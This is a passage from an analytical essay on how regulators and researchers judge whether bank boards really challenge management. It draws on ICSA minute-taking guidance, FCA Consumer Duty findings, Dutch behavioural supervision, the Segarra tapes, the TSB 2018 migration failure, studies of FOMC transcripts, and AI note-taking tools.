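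Minutes that show no challenge become a stronger sign of a weak board, since eight of the ten banks that still produce them have one. But the supervisor will identify only those eight of the 50 weak boards this way.

The best source on whether this happens in practice is ICSA's consultation on minute-taking, which drew 89 responses. *The practice of minuting meetings*, published by the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland (as ICSA is now called), explains that the consultation began because minutes were increasingly serving purposes beyond the board's own record. People from financial firms told ICSA that the PRA and FCA were using minutes to judge individual directors, which is difficult if the minutes name nobody. In many cases the directors themselves wanted to be named. Some organisations also recorded that a paper raised "no material issues", believing that this would satisfy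 a regulatory obligation. One respondent feared that directors who expect a regulator to read the minutes will reduce their debate to platitudes.

ICSA advises against writing minutes mainly for regulators, and says it would expect regulators to be "highly suspicious" of minutes obviously written that way. But the stock phrases in the invented AI launch example came from ICSA's own specimen wording.

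This is the opinion of practitioners who chose to respond. They are believable about what they were asked to write, but they did not measure how often minutes describe challenge that never took place. That would require comparing minutes with an independent account of the same meetings.

The Consumer Duty reports are a more recent example that shows some of the steps. The FCA complained about missing evidence in the first year and saw stronger governance and clearer board oversight in the second, according to Pensions Age's *Firms make progress on Consumer Duty reporting but gaps remain*. But in April 2026 the FCA wrote that many boards "did not adequately document the challenge they had provided", and it told them to set out their discussions, their questions and any follow-up they requested. The FCA assumed that these boards had provided challenge, but a board that leaves no record of its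 questions may not have asked any.

Firms had only a few months to respond, since the third round of reports was due in the third quarter of the year (A&O Shearman, *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next*, 2026). In *FCA sets expectations for stronger outcome focused governance*, the law firm TLT offers clients prompts for board challenge that match the FCA's expectations, help structuring minutes so that they clearly document the challenge, and mock challenge sessions before the board approves its report.

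A rehearsal may help directors, especially those who don't know the subject well enough to ask a useful question. A firm that wanted to stage a debate would also buy one. Nothing suggests that TLT's clients have staged debates, but a supervisor reading the finished minutes could not tell whether a director had learned to ask good questions or was reading from a script.

### Challenge, dissent and the case for asking

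Part of the difficulty is that people want different things from minutes. In July 2016 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that one company's minutes were often too thin to show what had happened, and that some were missing. The committee's chairman, Andrew Tyrie, had written to ICSA about minutes (Corporate Law and Governance, *UK*, 2016), and that October he called the institute's new guidance inadequate. He wanted minutes to record substantive disagreement among directors. ICSA (2016) replied by distinguishing challenge from dissent. It said that minutes should cover any material challenge, but that a director who argues against a plan and then accepts it has not dissented. It also said that the secretary should normally ask directors to confirm a formal disagreement before recording it.

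This is a reasonable rule for a board that takes collective responsibility, but it makes recorded dissent a poor measure of how much directors disagreed. ICSA had heard that boards reach the overwhelming majority of decisions by consensus, so a supervisor who looks only for dissenting votes will find very few, even at a bank whose directors argue at length.

Asking for a record of challenge may produce some actual challenge, which is a good reply to the charge of box-ticking. A director who knows the minutes will otherwise show her silence has a reason to read the papers and prepare a question, and a manager who expects that question has a reason to check the figures first. Even a planted question can lead to an unplanned discussion if the answer is bad enough. The FCA's second-year findings are consistent with this account, but better record-keeping would explain them equally well.

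British supervisors have long known that minutes alone are not enough. At the 2010 seminars mentioned earlier, firms complained that the FCA's predecessor paid too much attention to minutes. The officials agreed that supervisors should also look at committee meetings, informal discussions between executives and non-executives, and the quality of board papers. They still wanted minutes to show why a board made its decision.

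It is harder to invent the consequences of a director's question than the question itself. In its 2016 review, the ECB praised boards that set action points or asked for changes to management's proposals. If the minutes record that directors sent back a lending plan because its loss estimates were too optimistic, there should be an earlier version with different estimates and an analyst who had to redo them. Managers could still plant an easy flaw for the board to find, but they would have to plant it in several documents, and somebody outside the boardroom would probably notice.

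### Watching the board instead

Supervisors can also observe board meetings. When the ECB published its 2016 review, its top supervisor, Danièle Nouy, said her staff would sometimes do so to see "in a more practical sense" how well a board was working (Reuters' *ECB supervisors to attend some bank board meetings to raise concerns* (2016)).

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), had already developed a method for this. After the financial crisis it concluded that it had paid too much attention to banks' accounts and procedures and too little to how their leaders behaved. In 2011 it set up a team that included organisational psychologists, and it later described the team's work in a book, *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* (2015).

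In an assessment, supervisors first read documents, including minutes. They then interview directors separately, often after a questionnaire, and ask how the board reached particular decisions and what happens when somebody disagrees. Next they observe a meeting, focusing more on how the group handles a decision than on its merits. They note, for example, who speaks, whom the others ignore, and whether the chair closes a discussion before the doubters have finished. Finally they compare the sources and discuss the pattern with the board. If the minutes record lively debate but three directors say privately that nobody contradicts the chief executive, the comparison reveals a discrepancy that neither source would show alone.

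DNB found chief executives who dominated their boards, and directors who avoided conflict or settled on a solution before considering the alternatives. These are plausible causes of bad risk decisions, and minutes would rarely reveal them. But DNB was reporting on its own method, and it is much harder to show that the boards it assessed then made better decisions about risk than they otherwise would have.

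One objection is that directors behave differently when a supervisor is in the room. The ECB's 2024 draft warns that non-executive directors may challenge less if the chief executive sits through every committee meeting. A supervisor who can find a director unfit for the job is surely at least as inhibiting. Directors might ask more questions than usual to look diligent, or keep quiet about a problem they would rather solve before the supervisor hears of it.

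Defenders of observing boards answer that a group cannot easily suppress its habits for a whole meeting. A director who always defers to the chief executive will probably still glance at him before speaking. This argument is more convincing for how directors treat each other than for what they discuss, since a board can move an awkward subject to a dinner the night before. Interviewing directors separately partly solves this, because one of them may mention the dinner.

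Observation is also expensive, and a team that attends only one or two meetings will probably miss the decision that later matters. In the invented AI launch, an observer on 12 March would have seen an hour of honest debate but learned nothing about the chief executive's promise to his largest customer. An embedded inspector, a government official stationed at the company with continuing access to its people and records, would have been more likely to learn of it.

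### An examiner's own notes

Embedded inspectors keep records too, and their colleagues may not like what they write down. Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in October 2011 as one of its examiners at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, assigned to assess Goldman's legal and compliance work, including how it handled conflicts of interest. One such conflict arose when Goldman advised the pipeline company El Paso on its sale to Kinder Morgan, in which Goldman itself owned a large stake. In February 2012 Strine, then a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, sharply criticised the arrangement.

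Segarra concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide conflict-of-interest policy of the kind Fed guidance called for. By her account, colleagues had by then begun to dispute her notes of meetings with the bank. She said that after one meeting she brought up a Goldman employee's comment that some consumer laws did not apply to clients who were wealthy enough, and another regulator replied, "You didn't hear that." She bought a small recorder and taped about 46 hours of meetings and conversations.

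In September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts from Segarra's recordings. In one, made about a week before she lost her job, her superior Michael Silva spends about 40 minutes trying to talk her out of concluding that Goldman had no policy on conflicts of interest. Goldman had documents that dealt with conflicts, and he asks why she has to say there is no policy. Segarra says more senior people can overrule her after she submits her finding, but she will not change it herself. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after less than seven months.

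The New York Fed categorically rejected her allegations and said it based personnel decisions entirely on performance. Goldman said it did have policies on conflicts of interest, and pointed out that Segarra had applied for jobs there without success before she joined the Fed.

Silva had a point, since a few pages in a code of conduct might count as a weak policy instead of no policy, and a supervisor needs some way to stop one examiner's mistake from becoming an official finding. But the tapes are strong evidence that a superior pressed Segarra to change her conclusion before it entered the file. If she had agreed, a later reader would have seen only the milder version and would not have known that anyone had disagreed. The tapes cannot settle who was right about Goldman or whether Segarra was good at her job, and she chose what to record.

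Segarra sued in October 2013 under a law that protects bank regulators' employees who report possible violations of a law or regulation. A federal judge, Ronnie Abrams, dismissed the case in April 2014, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the following year. The Fed letter on compliance that Segarra had relied on was only advice, so a bank did not violate any law or regulation by ignoring it. No court decided why the New York Fed had fired her.

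Elderson insists that guidance is not binding, which protects banks from supervisors who treat advice as law. But much of what supervisors want from boards, including recorded challenge, exists only as guidance. Segarra's case shows that an American examiner who reports that a board is ignoring this guidance may not be protected by the law Segarra sued under if her managers object.

In November 2014, the day before a Senate hearing about the tapes, the Federal Reserve Board in Washington announced a review of whether its decision-makers were hearing about disagreements among examiners at the largest banks. The Fed had to look for evidence of challenge among its own staff, as supervisors do with boards, and the simplest remedy is much the same in both cases, which is to record the disagreement. Segarra had suggested this when she offered to submit her finding and be overruled, which would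 have left both opinions in the file.

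## TSB's 2018 computer migration: reconstructing a launch decision

A supervisor looking for evidence that directors had challenged a plan would have found some at TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers. Its directors held long sessions on the plan to move the bank to a new computer platform, had independent advisers to help them ask the right questions, and received a 972-page memo before approving the launch. TSB moved its customers over a weekend in April 2018. The data arrived intact, but up to 1.9 million people could not bank online afterward, according to BBC News' *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The Financial Conduct Authority (2022) counted 225,492 complaints and found that the bank did not return to normal until December.

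TSB's board asked a law firm, Slaughter and May (2019), to find out what had gone wrong. The bank's two regulators also investigated, working jointly, and fined it about £48 million in December 2022. Mishcon de Reya's *Following a joint investigation the PRA and FCA have fined TSB Bank* calls their findings virtually identical, so the two penalty notices are effectively one account. Because TSB settled in return for a 30% discount, no tribunal tested the findings.

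The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) gives the fuller account of what happened in the boardroom. The PRA often describes a board meeting without stating whether it relied on the minutes, but it usually says when it is drawing on board papers, emails or interviews.

### The timetable and the replan

TSB split from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept running on Lloyds's computers. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and wanted to replace the Lloyds system with a British version of its own platform, which its subsidiary Sabis would build and run. TSB's fallback, known as the carve-out, was to have another supplier run a copy of the Lloyds system.

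In board papers from late 2015, managers admitted that they had designed the plan backwards from a deadline at the end of 2017, and called it "aspirational". The evidence that two years would be enough was the plan itself and the fact that investors had already heard the date. The December 2015 minutes record that the directors feared giving up the carve-out and then finding that the migration had "stalled", which would leave the bank without a working system. The PRA found that the directors did not discuss how to assess whether Sabis could do the job. Sabis had never managed a large number of British subcontractors.

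In September 2017 managers told the board that they would miss the 5 November target. In their report, they conceded that the date had been "based on very little information" and promised to set a new one "once and with confidence". Nine days later TSB announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018. The board did not approve a plan for this until 24 October.

A consultancy's report from that September shows how optimistic the new plan was. At the pace of the previous five months, bank staff would need until May 2018 to finish checking that the system did what they required. If TSB cut the number of tests to 38,848, staff would need until the end of February. Managers planned to start later, run 39,278 tests and finish nearly all of them by the end of December. TSB's own risk staff judged the plan's assumptions reasonable, but said they had not had time for detailed checks. The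 PRA writes that the expected improvements and the assumptions behind them do not appear to have been "specifically discussed" with the board. That wording suggests the PRA was relying on the lack of any record of such a discussion.

### What the directors received

By the board meeting on 10 April 2018, one director had asked whether the programme had kept to the principles set out in the new plan. Managers answered in a short paper that they were still overlapping tests that should have been run one after another, had not completed a clean trial transfer of the data at the planned stage, and had dropped a separate phase of retesting. The minutes record the board's view that managers should give "an overall assessment that the amount of testing was appropriate and reasonable". Managers replied that they could not confirm this until 18 April.

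At the same meeting, the directors agreed to give Lloyds notice, which ended the carve-out. Anyone who compared these minutes with those from December 2015 could have seen that the board gave up its fallback before it knew whether the testing had been adequate.

Each of twelve business areas had to sign an attestation that it was ready, but since February all of them had relied on the IT department to confirm the tests of speed and capacity. Their approvals were therefore not twelve separate checks on those tests, and apparently nobody had explained this to the board.

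The directors received Sabis's assurance without its caveats. In a letter to TSB dated 5 April, Sabis expressed confidence that the platform was ready, mentioned a few unfinished tests and reported that three of its four critical suppliers had confirmed their own readiness. Most of these assurances depended on work that was not yet finished. TSB filed the letter in an electronic data room but left it out of the board papers. The directors instead got a single paragraph in which the IT department attested that Sabis "will have performed its obligations" and that the department was satisfied it could rely on Sabis's word.

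In February, TSB's internal auditors closed an action about missing design documents for the platform. "I'll stay quiet with audit but we must still push", a senior member of the IT department wrote in an email, and a colleague agreed that the auditors had closed it too early. Someone checking only the list of audit actions would have concluded that the problem was solved.

### The test that nobody minuted

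The new platform ran on two data centres that were supposed to share the work. TSB planned to test both together under a heavy load to match conditions at launch, and its testing committee confirmed the plan on 28 February. TSB later accepted a counter-proposal from Sabis to test only one. Testing both would have put cash machines and other services already on the platform out of action for three or four hours.

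Nobody documented the decision or took it back to the committee. The IT department considered it a technical matter with no risk, since a system that could cope using half its capacity should cope easily using all of it. That would have been true if the two data centres had been set up identically, but they were not. After the launch, the equipment sometimes sent customers who had logged in at one data centre to the other, which had no record of their session.

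A 65-page test report, circulated on the afternoon before the board's final meeting, did mention that the tests had used only one data centre, and treated this as a reason to expect better performance in real use. Heads of business areas relied on a two-page summary, sent at 5.19 that evening, which did not explicitly mention the limitation. The chair of the migration's main executive committee told the regulators in an interview that somebody should have escalated and formally recorded a decision to limit testing in this way.

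Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, said that if Slaughter and May was right, the decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board" (Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019)). The PRA's evidence supports his account of what the directors were told, but it doesn't suggest that anyone set out to deceive them. Those who knew of the decision may not have reported it because they saw no risk in it.

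### Approval, with conditions

On 18 April, eight essential functions, including text messages and fraud operations, still had to pass their tests or get a workaround, and four of the twelve attestations were missing. The board appointed a sub-committee that could let a team of executives begin the migration if managers resolved the outstanding issues or found suitable alternatives. Managers reported in a follow-up memo that they had done so. The sub-committee approved the start on 19 April, the executives began the next day, and on 22 April the sub-committee authorised them to finish.

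The formal record is most useful here because a reader can see what the board demanded and check whether managers supplied it. But all the board's conditions concerned problems that managers had already reported, so none dealt with the data centres.

The PRA had also been asking questions, and on 13 April it told TSB that it expected "a clear articulation of the risks which have been accepted and why". The directors discussed the PRA's concerns and were satisfied that managers had dealt with them. A list of accepted risks could not have included the missing test, because nobody had identified it as a risk.

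### The unasked questions

Credit Strategy's *TSB IT system not ready for 2018 migration, report finds* quotes Slaughter and May's finding that the directors had asked "a number of pertinent questions" but had missed some "common sense challenges". For example, they did not ask why, under the replan, the bank would be ready after a delay of only four months when some parts of the work were seven months late. According to Tech Monitor's *TSB's Slaughter and May Report*, the firm also found that the board had never substantively discussed whether to move nearly everything in one weekend, or asked its outside advisers about it.

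The minutes alone could have suggested that these questions were never asked, but could not have proved it. The PRA notes that the minutes of 10 and 18 April "do not indicate any questions or discussion" about the basis of an audit of Sabis, which had sampled services much simpler than those about to start. The secretary may have left such questions out, which is how Catherine Livingstone explained a similar gap in Commonwealth Bank's minutes. The PRA's case is stronger than one based only on an omission, because the minutes of 10 April did record the board's demand for an overall assessment of the testing.

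It is harder to tell from minutes which missing questions mattered, because directors leave many questions unasked at any meeting. The question about four months and seven months stands out only to someone who has compared the new date with progress reports on each part of the work. Slaughter and May had to work out what a careful director would have wanted to know and then look for it in the record.

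### TSB's objections and the problem of hindsight

TSB (2019) published the report in full but rejected parts of it. The bank argued that a key cause of the disruption was a difference between the two data centres, which TSB had specified should be identical. It also said that nothing the board saw suggested customers would suffer as they did. The directors had relied on attestations, assurances from suppliers, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees and "nine successful dress rehearsals and transition events". Outside experts had judged the project's governance rigorous. Pester called the report "a complex and confused read" (City A.M.'s *TSB IT meltdown*).

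TSB disagreed with Slaughter and May about how many defects the platform had. Slaughter and May counted 4,424 still open at launch. TSB, in its own analysis, considered only 98 applicable to the migration, a figure Slaughter and May said it reached by wrongly excluding whole categories. BBC News reports another comparison from the Slaughter and May report, between more than 2,000 defects and the roughly 800 that the board had heard of. An inspector who obtains a defect database still has to decide which defects to count.

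TSB is right that the directors could not have challenged a decision they had never heard of. Its list of evidence is less convincing, because it describes the transition events as successful. These events were early launches of particular services, and the PRA found that some had led to outages, slow recoveries and breaches of agreed service levels.

Technology's Legal Edge's *Managing migration and go live risk* (2023) acknowledges that hindsight makes it much easier to see what TSB could have done. One way to guard against hindsight is to rely on warnings that people wrote before the launch, such as the consultancy's forecast and the testing committee's original reason for using both data centres. What the board would have done with better answers is much less certain. Slaughter and May thought that it would have acted differently, according to ITPro's *TSB's IT disaster pinned on 'big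 bang' approach to migration*. But the directors had already accepted several broken principles and a list of unfinished functions, so they might have accepted one more limitation if the IT department had told them it was harmless. Even a test of both data centres might not have revealed the fault.

### What the formal record answered

Of the five questions asked about the imagined AI launch, TSB's formal record best answers the one about what changed as a result. A director's question led to a paper, and the board's conditions led to a follow-up memo.

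The record only partly shows what the directors knew. The board papers show what they received, but not what they read. The letter from Sabis is missing from those papers, but only a reader who already knew about it would notice. On alternatives, the record covers the carve-out and several possible dates, but contains no serious comparison between migrating in one weekend and migrating gradually.

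The PRA does not describe any director as opposing the launch. The clearest doubts came from IT staff, who raised them in emails, and from consultants and risk staff, whose reports combined warnings with general reassurance.

The resolutions record who decided and on what day. But on 23 February, almost two months before the board's final meeting, Sabadell had told investors in London that the migration would take place on 21 April. TSB had also learned in January that it needed to migrate by June to keep its method of calculating its required capital. The April vote was probably more than a formality, since TSB had always said it would not move until it was ready and had already postponed once, but the directors were voting on a date their parent company had announced. An inspector could have learned of that announcement from the news, whereas the promise in the AI example was private.

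### How long it took

A week after the launch, IBM (2018) gave TSB's board a presentation based on three days' work. Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration* reports that IBM had noticed TSB had no environment for testing with both data centres active, and had seen no evidence of "a rigorous set of go-live criteria". TSB later stressed that these were very early hypotheses, but the point about testing proved correct.

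Slaughter and May's report came out 19 months after the migration. As a private firm, Slaughter and May could not compel anyone to help, so it depended on TSB and Sabadell, which supplied more than 2.8 million documents. TSB had no editorial control over the text and had promised to publish it, but the firm still waited two months for direct access to the database of defects, after receiving extracts it called "largely incomplete and unworkable".

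Even with legal powers to demand documents and interviews, the regulators took four years and eight months to publish their findings on the bank. IBM's engineers could spot the missing test within days by examining how TSB had tested the system. Establishing who had agreed to drop the test, and whom they had told, took far longer, partly because nobody had written the decision down. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to manage and supervise the outsourcing, according to Freshfields.

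## The Federal Reserve's transcripts and studies of company minutes: does recording change debate?

Nobody at TSB wrote down the decision to test only one data centre, so a recording of the right conversation would have saved investigators a lot of time. But people may speak differently when they know that strangers will read their words. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the US Federal Reserve officials who set interest rates. In 1993 most of its members discovered that the Fed had been keeping transcripts of discussions they thought were private, and the Fed soon agreed to publish them.

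### Erased tapes and surviving typescripts

From the mid-1970s, Fed staff taped FOMC meetings to help them write the minutes. They later recorded over the tapes, which members believed had simply been erased, but first they typed out nearly everything and filed a copy. In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, a congressman angry about the Fed's secrecy, pressed it to be more open, and on 15 October most members learned of the typescripts on a conference call. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) tell the story in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had warned Congress that if members had to worry about half-formed ideas becoming public, the record would turn into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed to release the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 formally extended the policy to future meetings.

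Economists call this a natural experiment because the change came from outside and surprised nearly everyone it affected. Staff taped the meetings both before and after 1993, so the experiment tests the effect of learning that the public will read what was said, rather than the effect of recording itself.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, were the first to use it. In their model, members care about their reputations as experts. Someone who disagrees alone and turns out to be wrong looks foolish, so publishing the debate gives members a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. The transcripts matched this prediction. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement, both about the interest rate and about the "bias", the committee's hint about where rates might go next.

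A weakness of this comparison of averages before and after the change is that the economy also differed between 1990 and the mid-1990s, and officials argue more about interest rates at some points in the business cycle than at others.

### Better prepared and less inquisitive

Hansen and colleagues used software to analyse what the 19 members serving in late 1993 said during the four years on either side of the change. They treated two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members take turns presenting views of the economy that they have usually spent weeks preparing. In the policy discussion, the chairman sets out the interest rate he wants and the others respond.

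They also compared newcomers with veterans. Publication should matter more to a newcomer, who still has to earn a reputation, than to a member who has worked at the Fed for 25 years and already has one. A recession or a new fashion in economics could explain an equal change in both groups, but if newcomers change more in the same meetings, concern for reputation is a more likely explanation.

The figures for newcomers in the table show how much more they changed than colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed. All percentages are relative to the average before November 1993.

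| Change after 1993 | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words, all members | +9.5% | +30% |
| Separate remarks, all members | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions, all members | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers quoted, all members | +53% | +45% |
| Separate remarks, newcomers against veterans | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions, newcomers against veterans | No clear change | −52% |
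| Numbers quoted, newcomers against veterans | +48% | +78% |

After the change, the average member made about five remarks in a policy discussion, down from about six, and the remarks were longer. Members cited more figures and asked each other fewer questions. Newcomers raised a wider range of subjects in the economic discussion, which suggests that they had prepared more, but in the policy discussion they kept to a narrower range and spoke more like the other members.

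The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker than the evidence that they asked fewer questions. Hansen and colleagues estimated the probability of dissent from the topics a member talked about, rather than reading each speech and judging whether it dissented. They found that newcomers became about 3.5% more likely than veterans to go along with Greenspan. When they used Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent in the same comparison, the result was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

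The other figures also call for caution. After 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly for readability, which may have removed short interjections, so some of the missing remarks may have been spoken but edited out. Comparing newcomers with veterans solves this only if the editors trimmed both groups about equally. As a check, Hansen and colleagues also tested for effects as if the change had happened in October 1990, when there should have been none. They found almost none that were statistically significant, but newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by about as much as it did after the real change. They attribute this to noise and may be right, but it makes the rise after the real change weaker evidence of extra preparation.

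To judge whether the gain in preparation outweighed the loss of candour, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how well the topics one member raised predicted what other members talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, and their influence on what Greenspan said at the following meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on the method. The researchers conclude that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. That is a reasonable reading, but members could take up a newcomer's topics without learning anything from her, and the researchers don't claim that interest rates were better set as a result.

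The decline in questions is the most worrying change for anyone looking for signs of challenge. It was largest in the part of the meeting where members responded to the chairman's plan.

### Disagreement outside the record

FOMC votes understated disagreement both before and after 1993. Meade (2005) used the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 to record when members disagreed aloud with the proposed interest rate. In her revised figures, voting members did so 11.8% of the time. The official dissent rate was about 7.5%, according to the abstract of her original paper, so perhaps a third of the voting members who objected aloud then voted for the proposal anyway.

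Members without a vote that year objected 19.3% of the time. They may have felt freer to object because they had no vote to put on record. But the Fed's seven governors in Washington always vote, while most of the twelve regional bank presidents take turns. The non-voters were therefore all presidents, which may explain more of the difference.

More recent work on older meetings finds the same gap between what members said and how they voted. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, built a dataset from transcripts of meetings between 1966 and 1990. According to UT Austin's summary, *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), disagreement was pervasive, and members who seemed to care less about inflation often just believed that reducing it would lead to more job losses. The committee still usually presented a united front, largely because of the chair's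 power. Minutes that recorded only the votes would have hidden the disagreement and the reasons for it. Fear of publication can't fully explain the gap, because most of these members did not know that the typescripts existed.

Publication may also have moved some arguments outside the meeting. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, wrote that Greenspan would visit each governor's office in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. When Hansen and colleagues dropped the governors from their analysis, their main results became stronger, so those visits don't explain why other members asked fewer questions. But the visits might explain why governors dissented less. Calomiris (2020) argues that officials negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and reports that governors dissented 208 times between 1957 and 2013, with only four of those dissents after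 1993. That is more than five a year through 1993 and one every five years afterward. The presidents' dissents fell much less, from about 4.6 a year to 3.6.

The presidents kept dissenting, which suggests that fear of publication alone did not stop the governors. The governors worked in the same building as the chairman and could settle things with him privately, in office visits that nobody transcribed. Greenspan's growing authority could also account for much of the change.

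The record of a single meeting can also mislead. Meyer's memoir says the meetings were not an empty ritual, because an argument made at one often had an effect at the next. He listened closely because the discussion "could change my mind, even if it could not change my vote" that day. Someone who read only the first meeting's record would conclude that the argument had failed.

### From a central bank to a company board

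The prospect of publication would probably improve preparation less on a company board than at the Fed. The FOMC answers much the same question eight times a year. Its staff set out several possible policies without recommending one, and the regional presidents have their own economists. A company's outside directors face a different question at each meeting and get most of their information from the managers whose plan they are judging. If they expected publication, they could read the board papers more carefully, but they could not easily collect their own test results.

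The loss of candour might be greater on a company board than at the Fed. An FOMC member who says something foolish risks embarrassment five years later, while a director risks hearing her words read out in court as soon as something goes wrong. But many directors are near the end of successful careers, and at the Fed the people with established reputations changed least. Publication would probably do most boards more harm than good, but nobody has tested this, and confidential reading by an inspector might affect debate much less than publication would.

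The Bank of England compromised by publishing transcripts of only part of its interest-rate committee's meetings. In 2014 it was already taping the meetings as a back-up to the minute-writers' notes, according to its *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings* (2014). The Bank asked Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, whether it should publish transcripts. The committee met over two days, with free discussion on the first and mostly prepared statements on the second, and Warsh recommended publishing only the second day. The London School of Economics credits research by one of its professors, Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, with helping to resist calls to publish everything. The Bank adopted Warsh's plan in 2015, with an eight-year delay before publication.

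Hansen and colleagues approve of publishing transcripts of only the second day, because members do their thinking beforehand and publication can only encourage them to prepare better. But the first day is when a member might change her mind, so the published transcripts omit what an outsider studying the committee's judgement would most want to read.

Warsh, who now chairs the Fed, launched a review in June 2026 that could change how it makes and explains decisions (The Straits Times, *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review as rates remain*, 2026). Robert Hetzel, a former Richmond Fed official, wants the Fed to release transcripts and staff forecasts sooner (Koroes, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, 2026). A shorter delay would probably strengthen both effects found after 1993, since more members would still have careers to protect when the transcripts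 came out.

### Reading company minutes in bulk

Company boards don't publish transcripts, but two groups of researchers have obtained large collections of minutes. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, in *What do Boards Really Do?*, studied detailed minutes from Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. NBER's summary of the working paper, which has the same title, describes a year of minutes from each company between 2007 and 2009, covering 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. It gives the number of companies as nine, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's own summary gives it as eleven.

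In the working paper, boards disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time. They asked for more information or an update on 8% of the issues they discussed, and took the initiative on 8.1%. Because a meeting covers several issues, the board did at least one of these things in 63% of meetings. An outsider who counted only open disagreements would miss most of the signs that directors were not simply agreeing.

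Managers offered the board a single option on 99% of issues. So when the minutes of a launch decision mention no alternatives, the reason may be that managers gave the board none, rather than that the secretary left them out.

A disagreement rate of 3.3% could come from a timid board or from a strong one whose chief executive has learned not to propose things it will reject. The minutes can't show which, because abandoned proposals never reach the agenda. The study also covers only a handful of companies in one small country, too few to establish a normal rate for boards elsewhere, and a government shareholder may want different things from directors than private investors do. The study's advantage is that it counts what happened across hundreds of ordinary meetings, whereas minutes that surface in lawsuits come from companies already in trouble.

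*Inside the Boardroom* (Bennett, Puri and Soto, 2024) has the opposite problem, because its minutes come from American community banks that failed. These banks had smaller boards than large listed banks, with a higher proportion of insiders. The boards normally met once a month for about two hours. When a bank got into difficulty, its board held fewer regular meetings and more impromptu ones.

Since every bank in the collection failed, the study can describe how boards behave as trouble grows but can't identify which habits cause failure. Banks that survived a bad year may have held just as many emergency meetings. The change in timing is still useful to an outsider, because a list of meeting dates can show when a board became worried even if the minutes contain little detail. A secretary can also soften the wording of minutes much more easily than hide extra meetings that several people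 attended.

Neither study had an independent record of the meetings to check the minutes against, so neither shows how often minutes omit a challenge or record one that was never made.

### How far a line in the minutes should move a reader

An example with invented numbers can show why those two error rates matter. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that directors challenged a risky proposal. The company's secretary keeps brief minutes, so she records only 30% of real challenges, but she never makes one up. This time the minutes mention no challenge.

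If directors challenge managers in 100 of 200 such meetings and the secretary leaves out 70 of those challenges, her minutes will record no challenge for 170 meetings, including the 100 that had none. Directors did challenge managers in 70 of those 170 meetings, or 41%, so the outsider, who started at 50%, learns fairly little from such minutes.

At another company, the minutes record challenge at 95 of every 100 meetings where it occurred and at 85 of every 100 where it did not. Of these 180 reports of challenge, 95 (53%) are true, so a report barely improves on the outsider's starting estimate of 50%.

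The strength of a piece of evidence depends on how much more often it appears when there was a challenge than when there wasn't. The table shows the same calculation for two more cases.

| What the outsider finds | How often, if directors challenged | How often, if they did not | Chance of real challenge, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence from the brief secretary | 70% | 100% | 41% |
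| Challenge reported where minutes nearly always report it | 95% | 85% | 53% |
| Silence where minutes nearly always report challenge | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| A revised proposal with new figures, soon after the meeting | 40% | 4% | 91% |

A revised proposal is strong evidence of a real challenge because managers rarely redo their figures for no reason. Most real challenges don't produce one, but that does little to weaken the evidence when one exists.

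Several sets of minutes that record no challenge can be much more informative than one, but not always. Suppose a board either challenges managers at all ten of its meetings in a year or never does. If the secretary who writes brief minutes decides separately each time whether to record a challenge, and has a 70% chance of leaving it out, the chance that she omits all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Ten sets of minutes with no recorded challenge would lower the outsider's estimate of the chance that the board challenged managers from 50% to about 3%.

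But the 30% might instead be an average across secretaries, three in ten of whom always record challenge while the rest never do. Ten silences would then be no more informative than one, and the answer would stay at 41%. This is why the Commonwealth Bank minutes had to be compared with others by the same secretary. The same problem affects the Delaware cases, where years of silence about safety counted heavily against directors. That silence is strong evidence only if whoever wrote the minutes would have recorded any discussion of safety.

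### AI note-takers in the boardroom

An AI note-taking tool takes audio from a video call or a microphone in the room. It typically transcribes the speech, names the speakers and drafts a summary, which the secretary edits into minutes. Depending on the settings, the company may have an audio file, a transcript and several drafts as well as the approved text. The tool can transcribe a figure wrongly or attribute a remark to the wrong director, and it misses anything said in the corridor beforehand.

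*New Valley Bank & Trust* is a case study by OnBoard, a company that sells such a tool. The customer, a Massachusetts bank with about 40 employees, wanted detailed records for itself and for regulators, without making anyone choose between taking notes and joining the discussion. The case study is advertising, so it isn't evidence that the minutes were accurate. But the motive is believable, because at a small bank the person taking the minutes may be a senior manager whose opinion the others need.

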